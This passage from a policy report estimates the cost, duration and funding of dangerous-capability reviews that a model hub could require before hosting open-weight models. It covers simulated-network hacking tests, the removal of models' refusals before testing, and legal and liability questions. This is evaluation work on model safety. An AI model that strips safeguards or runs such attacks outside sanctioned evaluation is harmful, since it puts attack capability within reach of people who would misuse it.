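Ten network runs may not be enough, though. If a model completes the attack once in 100 attempts on average, ten runs would show no success about 90% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a success. Those 300 runs would cost about $14,000 for GLM-5.2 and $360 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers pay the same prices, so evaluators should allow for more attempts when a model is cheap to run.

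Trying several prompts and tools multiplies the cost again. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, collects prices for tests of AI agents. In one comparison of agent setups, which cost $22,000 in total, the most expensive setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once, or roughly $4,400 per model. Running everything eight times to check how reliable the scores are would cost about $320,000. One run of a single benchmark, GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, cost up to $2,829, and PaperBench, in which a model has to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

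An expensive evaluation doesn't necessarily show the most a model can do. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 got 40% of the tasks right, while another, with a different model and software, got 42% for $171.

### From one model to 3 million

At $860 per model, testing the 6,500 safeguard-stripped models that Transformer counted on Hugging Face would cost about $5.6 million. Testing all 3 million models on the platform would cost about $2.6 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Hugging Face's annualised revenue as $150 million, so the first cost is about 4% of a year's revenue and the second is about 17 years' worth.

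The larger figure is too high, because many uploads are far smaller than GLM-5.2 and many don't generate text. But even at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price, the total would be about $67 million, nearly half of the revenue. A hub can't put every upload through tests like AISI's. It could probably afford the $5.6 million, but would waste most of it on copies of the same few models.

Written questions are much cheaper. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes an example from the research group Epoch AI in which OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to reach 75% on a graduate-level science test. By mid-2026 a newer model reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. At those prices the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test would cost between 13 cents and $97, perhaps somewhat more because many include photographs. SecureBio's main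 expense was presumably the time of the 68 virologists who wrote questions for the test.

Evaluators can also cut the computing for some written tests to a hundredth and still rank models in nearly the same order, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Tests of agents shrink only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts solved. That works for ranking models, but it would be unsuitable for a capability review because it discards the hardest tasks, where a dangerous new ability would show up first.

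A hub could therefore test many thousands of language models with written questions but run the more expensive attack tests on perhaps a few hundred. It would have to choose which uploads get the attack tests.

### Hardware for the largest models

Token prices apply only when a company already runs the model and spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers. For an unpublished model, the developer might be the only company doing that, and nobody would be offering a copy that doesn't refuse requests. The evaluator would therefore have to rent the hardware.

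*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the model's weights take up 1.5 terabytes and that mainly organisations with significant infrastructure can run it. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an evaluator would need at least 11 of them to hold Kimi K3, and in practice probably 16, which is two standard servers. The Hugging Face article assumes $2.50 an hour for the older H100. At that rate, 16 chips would cost $960 a day, or about $21,000 for a 22-day review. The evaluator would pay for the chips even while repairing a broken test. Hardware for the largest models would therefore cost much more than an estimate based on AISI's token prices.

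Compressing a model can reduce the memory a review needs. CAISI halved the memory for GLM-5.2 by running a version that stores each parameter in one byte instead of two, and checked that this didn't noticeably lower the scores. Kimi K3 can't be compressed much further, since its 2.8 trillion parameters already take up only 1.5 terabytes, or about half a byte each.

### Building and replacing the tests

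AISI hasn't published what Zero Energy cost, but it took five months to design, build and secure. If four specialists worked on it full time at $250,000 a year each, which is a guess, their labour cost about $420,000. Spread over ten models, that is $42,000 each.

A simulated network is expensive because it has to resemble a real one. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that ordinary hacking puzzles usually run on a few Linux machines that can all connect to one another. A company network has several operating systems, firewalls between its parts and software that detects intruders. Attacking one also involves misleading clues and tedious searching, which puzzle designers leave out because human players would find them boring. Software can generate networks automatically, but Ghanem says it is poor at making the parts fit together, for example by putting a document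 on one machine that reveals something useful about another. AISI therefore built its own networks out of virtual machines on large physical servers.

Ghanem, who worked on these networks at AISI, thinks few suitable ones exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Ghanem adds that this is probably a good thing. A hub that hired such people would take them away from defence. SpecterOps lists no prices for its ready-made networks. Most networks on the market are for training people, and Ghanem found that they often limit what the player can try, which makes them poor tests of a model that has to work out its own approach.

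Tests also need to be replaced often. AISI has built a series of harder networks since April 2026, when a model first completed The Last Ones. A hub would need to replace its tests less often, because The Last Ones was still hard enough in July to distinguish between open-weight models. If AISI shared or licensed its older networks, a hub could use them for months without paying for new ones.

### The people

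An evaluator's staff have to spend a lot of time setting up the model, removing its refusals, repairing tests that break and reading the logs. On two of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, the test environment caused errors in about 40% of runs, and someone has to separate those from genuine failures. When there are hundreds or thousands of runs, AISI uses software to summarise where the model got stuck. But in early 2025, when Ghanem gave the talk, the fastest way to judge malware written by a model was still to have a person grade it.

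Three specialists spending three weeks on one model would cost about $43,000, using the same guess of $250,000 a year each. Adding $21,000 for hardware and $42,000 for a share of the test network brings a thorough cyber review of a very large model to roughly $100,000. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and it doesn't include biology. Even so, the $860 covers only a small fraction of this cost. At $100,000 each, 1% of Hugging Face's revenue would pay for about 14 reviews a year.

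Reviewing 6,500 stripped models at nine weeks of specialist time each would take more than 1,100 years of work, and AISI has a little over 100 technical staff.

Human baselines cost more than the model runs they are compared with, except when they come free from public hacking competitions, where hundreds of people have already tried the puzzles. AISI has to find people to attempt its own puzzles. At about $120 an hour, an expert's 20-hour attempt at The Last Ones would cost $2,400, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. For RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost up to about $68,000 at that rate. But an evaluator pays for each test's baseline only once and can then compare any number of models with it.

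Laboratory trials cost far more. Nobody seems to have published the cost of Active Site's trial, but its size allows a rough estimate. If all 153 participants had attended every session, they would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory, which would cost about $480,000 at $20 an hour. The team of four that ran it for more than a year would cost at least another $1 million, not counting the laboratory, materials and models. A hub couldn't justify that for one upload, so a trial would make sense only as a shared expense.

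### How long the tests take

| Test | What it covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by AISI | Attacks on simulated networks, including Zero Energy | 4 days of testing |
| Kimi K3, by AISI and CAISI | Hacking only, without the weights | 7 days from online release to result |
| GLM-5.2, by CAISI | General ability, hacking and safeguards, but no stripped copy | 22 days from release of the weights to the finished assessment |
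| Novices in a laboratory, by Active Site | Whether models of mid-2025 help beginners | 8 weeks of sessions, more than a year in all |

The figures for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are upper limits on testing time, because the institutes may not have started on the day of release.

Running the model is rarely the slowest part of a review. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13, so it must have done several of the 12 runs at once. With enough hardware, an evaluator could finish even GPT-6 Astra's runs, which took a median of 42.6 hours, within a few days. But more hardware doesn't make people read the logs faster, and it doesn't help if the only available virologist is busy with another model.

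In its 22 days, CAISI left out several parts of a capability review. An evaluator could do much of the missing work alongside the other tests, so a full review might take about a month if the specialists were available. That is a guess, since no one has yet done such a review for a hub.

### Who loses from a delay

The developer loses most from a delay, because a leading open-weight model doesn't lead for long. Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 at hacking, appeared online exactly a month after it. If a hub had delayed GLM-5.2 by 22 days, Z.ai would have lost most of its time in the lead and had a strong reason to upload the model elsewhere.

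Reviews also hurt users by delaying their access to models. A two-month review of GLM-5.2 would have left Hugging Face's staff without it when they investigated the July break-in. A 22-day hold would do less harm. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and the hold would lengthen that lag by 10% to 18%. The delay would also give defenders more time, which would partly offset the loss to users by benefiting people who never download the model.

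Delaying the release of a model's weights matters much less if the developer offers the model online first. In the 11 days between Kimi K3's online launch and the release of its weights, Moonshot could charge customers for using the model while AISI and CAISI tested it. A 22-day review that started on the day of the online launch would have delayed the weights by only 11 more days. If Moonshot had given the evaluators the weights a couple of weeks before the online launch, the review would not have delayed the release.

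The online version wouldn't help companies that can't send confidential data to Moonshot's servers or researchers who want to study the weights, so they would still have to wait. A small developer with no online service would bear the whole delay, although few small developers make models strong enough to need a full review.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tests

Roodman and Bye estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If that rate held for hacking, running AISI's set of tests on a model as good as GLM-5.2 would cost about $66 in mid-2027.

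A hub shouldn't count on the full saving. Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, but not hacking. They also tracked the cheapest model that reaches each score, whereas a hub has to test whichever model it receives. GLM-5.2 cost almost 40 times as much per network run as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out earlier.

Tests are also getting longer, because a test doesn't show a model's limits if the model solves everything in it. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the tokens needed grow in proportion, the longer tests will cancel most of the fall in price, so an up-to-date test will cost about as much to run next year as it does now.

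On Zero Energy, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even $168 is about twice what Opus 4.5 cost on the easier network.

Human baselines, by contrast, cost more as models improve, because the tasks take people longer. In March 2025 the best models could handle tasks that take a person about an hour, and by November 2026 the best public ones could handle tasks that take up to 27 hours. At $120 an hour, paying ten experts to attempt one task of that length would have cost about $1,200 in March 2025 and would cost about $32,000 now.

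## Who would run the parts of a review and who would pay

A thorough cyber review of one very large model might cost $100,000, while written questions for a small one cost a few dollars. A hub can divide this work among several evaluators, and it has no reason to put every uploader through the same process. For example, a university group of four might upload an existing open-weight model it has adapted to translate Yoruba, while a large laboratory might upload an original model that may be the strongest open-weight model yet.

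### Splitting the work

The laboratory can do most of the testing itself, because it has the hardware and knows the model. Outsiders should do the work that depends on judgement or secret material, and check a sample of the rest. One sensible division would be:

| Step | Large laboratory | University group |
|---|---|---|
| Trace what the model derives from | Hub | Hub |
| Remove the refusals and run public tests | Laboratory | Hub, with a short set of written questions |
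| Recheck a sample and try to beat the scores | Independent evaluator | Nobody |
| Test hazardous biology | Government institute or SecureBio | Nobody, unless the group trained on biological data |
| Decide | Hub | Hub, usually the same day |

The review would barely affect the university group. The hub would compare the group's translation model with the original, and much higher scores on dangerous subjects would suggest that the group had trained it on more than Yoruba. A small model trained on pathogen data would need a specialist reviewer, even if it cost little to make.

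Rerunning a sample of the laboratory's tests is a fairly good way to catch false figures. Suppose the laboratory reports on 40 tasks and has understated its results on four. An outsider who reruns ten tasks chosen at random has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and one who reruns 20 has about a 95% chance. The outsider should choose the tasks only after the laboratory has handed in its report.

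Rerunning a test won't expose weak elicitation, so the outside reviewer should spend most of their time trying to beat the lowest scores with other prompts and tools.

For the biology tests, a government institute could give the hub more than a yes or no. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* suggests that institutes work with security agencies to turn classified findings into guidance that doesn't reveal vulnerabilities. It also describes two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by RAND. Both concluded that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, but RAND, which studied general language models, was much more worried than the National Academies, which studied specialised design tools. A hub therefore has to specify which kind of model it is asking about.

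### What a hub needs before it relies on someone else's verdict

The hub's staff can't repeat every test, so they need reports in a common format that they can compare. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, so that others can verify their claims more easily.

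The hub also has to announce its threshold before anyone starts testing. American state laws let each developer define the level of ability it considers catastrophic, so two laboratories can both report a model as "below threshold" and mean different things. A hub could announce that it will commission a deeper review of any model that manages to run its own code by exploiting even one ExploitBench flaw. Under that rule, Kimi K3 would not have needed a deeper review in July.

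The evaluator must have tested the same file that the hub is about to publish. The hub can check this by comparing the evaluator's checksum with the upload's, and would check again whenever the developer replaced the file. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one of the weights. Evaluators sometimes compress a model to save memory, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, so they would have to record the original's checksum and how they compressed it.

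Developers need a way to appeal because tests break and evaluators make mistakes. A developer should see the report before the hub acts on it, and be able to ask for a second evaluator if it can point to a specific error. But developers will not appeal mistaken approvals, and if only rejections are challenged, evaluators will learn that leniency causes them less trouble. The hub could correct for this by letting a government institute or a second evaluator object to an approval before publication.

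### Getting the weights before release

The laws in California, New York and Illinois make early access fairly easy. They don't count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deploying it, so the laboratory wouldn't yet owe the report due on release.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often give outside evaluators limited access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected to a proposal that developers give evaluators enough time, engineering help, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access. It argued that this went far beyond current norms and that evaluators should work under strict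 confidentiality. That argument is reasonable for a closed model but much weaker for one whose weights will be public within a month.

Early access creates a risk of leaks. A leak only brings the release forward if the model would have passed the review, but if it would have failed, the leak causes the harm that the review was meant to prevent. Evaluators can't know which is the case until the tests are finished, so they have to guard every model as if it will fail.

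In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data held by different organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the two will study how to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. In principle, the laboratory could keep its weights private, SecureBio could do the same with its virology questions, and each would see only the scores.

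This might have helped with Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI had to test before they had the weights. But the agreement covers research, and a hub can't order it as a service. NIST's example of its use is about AI's effect on workers' productivity, not weapons. Retraining a model this way would also be harder, because the evaluator would have to run hazardous training material on the laboratory's machines without letting the laboratory read it. For open-weight models, handing over the files is simpler.

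CAISI also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers entered these agreements voluntarily, but a hub could make early access a condition of hosting.

### What the law already requires

Several laws make developers publish safety information or bring in outsiders, but none of the four below puts these duties on a hub just for storing other people's models.

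| Law | Whom it covers | Outside check | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | None, but large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | None, with the same disclosure | Developer, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
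| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| EU AI Act, through a voluntary code | Developers of the most advanced models on the EU market | Independent tests, with exemptions | Developer |

The university group would owe nothing under any of these laws because it would fall far below the thresholds, and New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The laboratory would be covered if it passed both thresholds. A hub can't tell from a model's weights how much computing was used to train it, and a model trained efficiently could be dangerous and still fall below the computing threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

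All three state laws place their duties on whoever trained the model, even though they define deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which is what hubs do.

None of the state definitions depends on a developer's nationality. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A Chinese developer above the thresholds could therefore owe a report, though New York might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The EU's rules clearly cover foreign companies, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

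Under the publication duties in all three states, a developer may publish its report at the same time as the model, but a hub would need the report weeks earlier.

The Illinois audit is the strongest of the American requirements, but it doesn't address the hub's question. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the act, including whether it followed its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test any model, and a developer could pass by faithfully following a lax framework. The audit would still be useful because the auditor can see unredacted documents and could confirm that the developer ran the tests it reported.

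The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court. A developer's lawyers may therefore want the auditors to write down as little as possible, and would probably resist sharing the full report with a hub.

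California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. New York's bill began with one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has given auditors two years less than that version would have.

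The EU's code comes closest to a capability review. Developers who sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside test if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The think tank interface had proposed granting exemptions only after a four-week search failed, partly so that new evaluators could count on customers.

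The "similarly safe" exemption would be a bad rule for a hub if the comparison were with a closed model. A closed model's safety may depend on filters, and anyone who downloads a model from the hub can leave such filters out.

The code's drafters assumed that its safety duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is subject to these duties, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold. That would keep the number of reviews manageable, but it could exempt open-weight models that trail the leaders by a few months and can still do serious harm.

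### Earlier plans for sharing responsibility

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published the most detailed plan that includes hubs, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, in 2023. An expanded version in 2024 assigned each safety measure to particular groups. Developers would test their own models for misuse and give outside researchers controlled access. Hubs would moderate what they host. For models that meet certain criteria, they could also review the documentation before upload to check whether it showed appropriate testing, and they would publish their checklist.

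Partnership on AI saw two problems with review before upload. Developers who release frequent small updates would find it cumbersome, and it could turn a hub from a neutral platform into a publisher. Exempting small updates would easily reduce the first problem, as long as someone checks that they are small. The second is harder to solve, because a hub that approves a model may take on more responsibility for it than one that never reviewed it.

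The guidance was voluntary, and no hub appears to have adopted the review before upload. Lawmakers have since written versions of the developers' duties into law, but not the hubs'.

*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, weighed restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA worried that restrictions would push investment and talent to more permissive countries, and that the risks would remain if those countries kept publishing weights. Monitoring would cost the government a lot and could burden smaller companies, but NTIA recommended it, with restrictions possible later if the evidence justified them.

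CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are a modest version of that policy. But NTIA expected the government to gather information from developers, platforms and auditors, and no hub has a public arrangement to supply that information. The government's current review programme for advanced models reportedly excludes open-weight models.

### Who would pay

If the laboratory hires its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because the laboratory will decide on the next contract. Illinois tries to limit this problem in its audits by barring the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and by barring payment that depends on the findings. But the developer still picks the auditor and can replace a strict one the next year. A hub could do better by charging the laboratory and choosing the evaluator itself. A fee of $100,000 would hardly matter to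 the laboratory, but the university group couldn't pay even a small fraction of it and would upload its model elsewhere.

If the hub pays for the review, the university group can upload for free and the evaluator has no reason to please the laboratory. But the hub saves money each time it classifies a model as low-risk. The laboratory would also have less reason to test its model carefully, since someone else would do it for free. Rival hubs could copy the published verdicts without paying, which would be good for safety but would discourage any hub from going first.

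There is a good case for funding reviews with taxes, because most of the people at risk from a dangerous model have never visited a hub. Public funding also makes the evaluator financially independent of both the laboratory and the hub. But politicians can cut the budget or change the priorities, and voters may dislike paying to test a foreign company's model for a platform owned by Nvidia. A public body with legal powers may also have too few staff. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit faster, as Britain's AISI does.

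A pooled fee would spread the cost among large developers whether or not they uploaded anything that year. New York and Illinois already fund the administration of their laws this way, by charging each large developer a pro rata share. Neither law's fee clause specifies what the shares are proportional to. Suppose ten companies fund a pool that needs $1.4 million a year, enough for 14 large reviews. One has $10 billion in revenue and the other nine have $500 million each. With equal shares, each company would pay $140,000. With shares based on revenue, the largest would pay about $966,000 and the others about $48,000 each.

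A pool probably does the least damage to an evaluator's independence, because no developer can withdraw its business after a bad result. The university group would pay nothing. But companies that sell only closed models would pay to test their open-weight competitors, and they might use their influence over the pool to demand stricter reviews. Developers abroad might refuse to contribute. A hub could make payment a condition of hosting for large companies, but then some would move to a hub that didn't charge.

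Philanthropy already supports much of this field, including METR. Donors can pay for work that no company wants to fund, and the university group would again pay nothing. But a donor can lose interest, and developers may suspect an evaluator of sharing its donors' views on open models. Donations are better suited to shared resources, such as virology questions, human baselines and laboratory trials, than to verdicts on individual models, because a hub can't promise every developer an answer within a month if the money depends on next year's grant.

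### Who bears the cost of a wrong verdict

If the hub published the laboratory's model and a criminal used it to shut down several hospitals, the patients and the hospitals would bear most of the losses. Victims could not sue under the New York or Illinois law, so they would have to rely on other laws. Both states cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the fines punish failures such as not filing a report or breaking the company's own framework, not the harm itself.

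New York's law also leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible, such as the evaluator who cleared the model or the hub that published it. A small nonprofit evaluator couldn't pay for a disaster, so it would want insurance or a contract that limited its liability. Such a limit may be the only way to get evaluators to take the work, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

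A wrong rejection hurts different people depending on the model. The laboratory loses part of its short lead, but it has lawyers and can upload to another hub. If the hub mistakenly flagged the Yoruba model, the university group might give up. Potential users may never have heard of the translation tool, so they wouldn't complain about losing it.

The three state laws count an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If refusing the laboratory's model would cost the company and its users $10 million, then by a rough calculation refusal is the better choice when publication would add more than a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster. Evaluators can't measure that chance nearly precisely enough, so the decision will depend heavily on judgement.

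If the hub decided alone, it would probably approve more models than this calculation justifies. It would certainly lose downloads if it refused a popular model, but it would pay only a small part of the $1 billion if it published a dangerous one. Officials at a government institute have the opposite incentive, since the public would blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delay.

Hubs could reduce the harm from both errors by adding an option between publishing a model and refusing it. The Centre for Future Generations suggests giving the riskiest models only to verified researchers, as UK Biobank does with its medical data, or letting people use a model in a closed environment without downloading it. The laboratory's model would then reach fewer criminals if the evaluator had missed a risk, and researchers could still work with it if the evaluator had been too cautious. But a single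 verified user could leak the weights, so a hub should use this option only for borderline cases and refuse any model that clearly fails.
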